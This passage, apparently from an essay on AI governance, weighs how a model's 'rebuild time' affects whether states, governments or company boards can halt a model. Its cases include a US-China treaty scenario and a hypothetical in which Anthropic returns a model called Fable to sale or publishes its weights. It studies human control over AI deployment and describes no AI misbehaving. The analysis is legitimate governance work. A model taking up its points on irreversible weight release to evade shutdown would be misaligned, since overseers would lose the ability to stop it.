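Rebuild time matters most when a party wants to go on, no court or investor can make it stop, and others could not undo what it achieved. These conditions best fit a powerful state under a treaty. The United States and China control their own police, courts and data centres, so neither can rely on domestic law to restrain the other. If one of them sought a decisive military advantage from AI, the other would need to detect the attempt and stop it before it succeeded. A long R would help only if the other country was prepared to act.

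Rebuild time matters less for a company within reach of a government that wants to restrain it, because the government can threaten its revenue, suppliers and executives whether the company needs an hour or a year to restart its model. Rebuild time becomes important again if the company can move to a country that will protect it, or if its own government decides to help it. A company board has fewer powers than a government, so it depends more on keeping the staff and controlling the computers. A short R is dangerous for a board mainly because it strengthens the other side in negotiations.

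The party's goal can matter as much as its identity. If Anthropic had put Fable back on sale, the government could have shut it down again the next day. The threat of prosecution might have kept the company from publishing the model's weights, but if it had published them, no later order could have recovered every copy.
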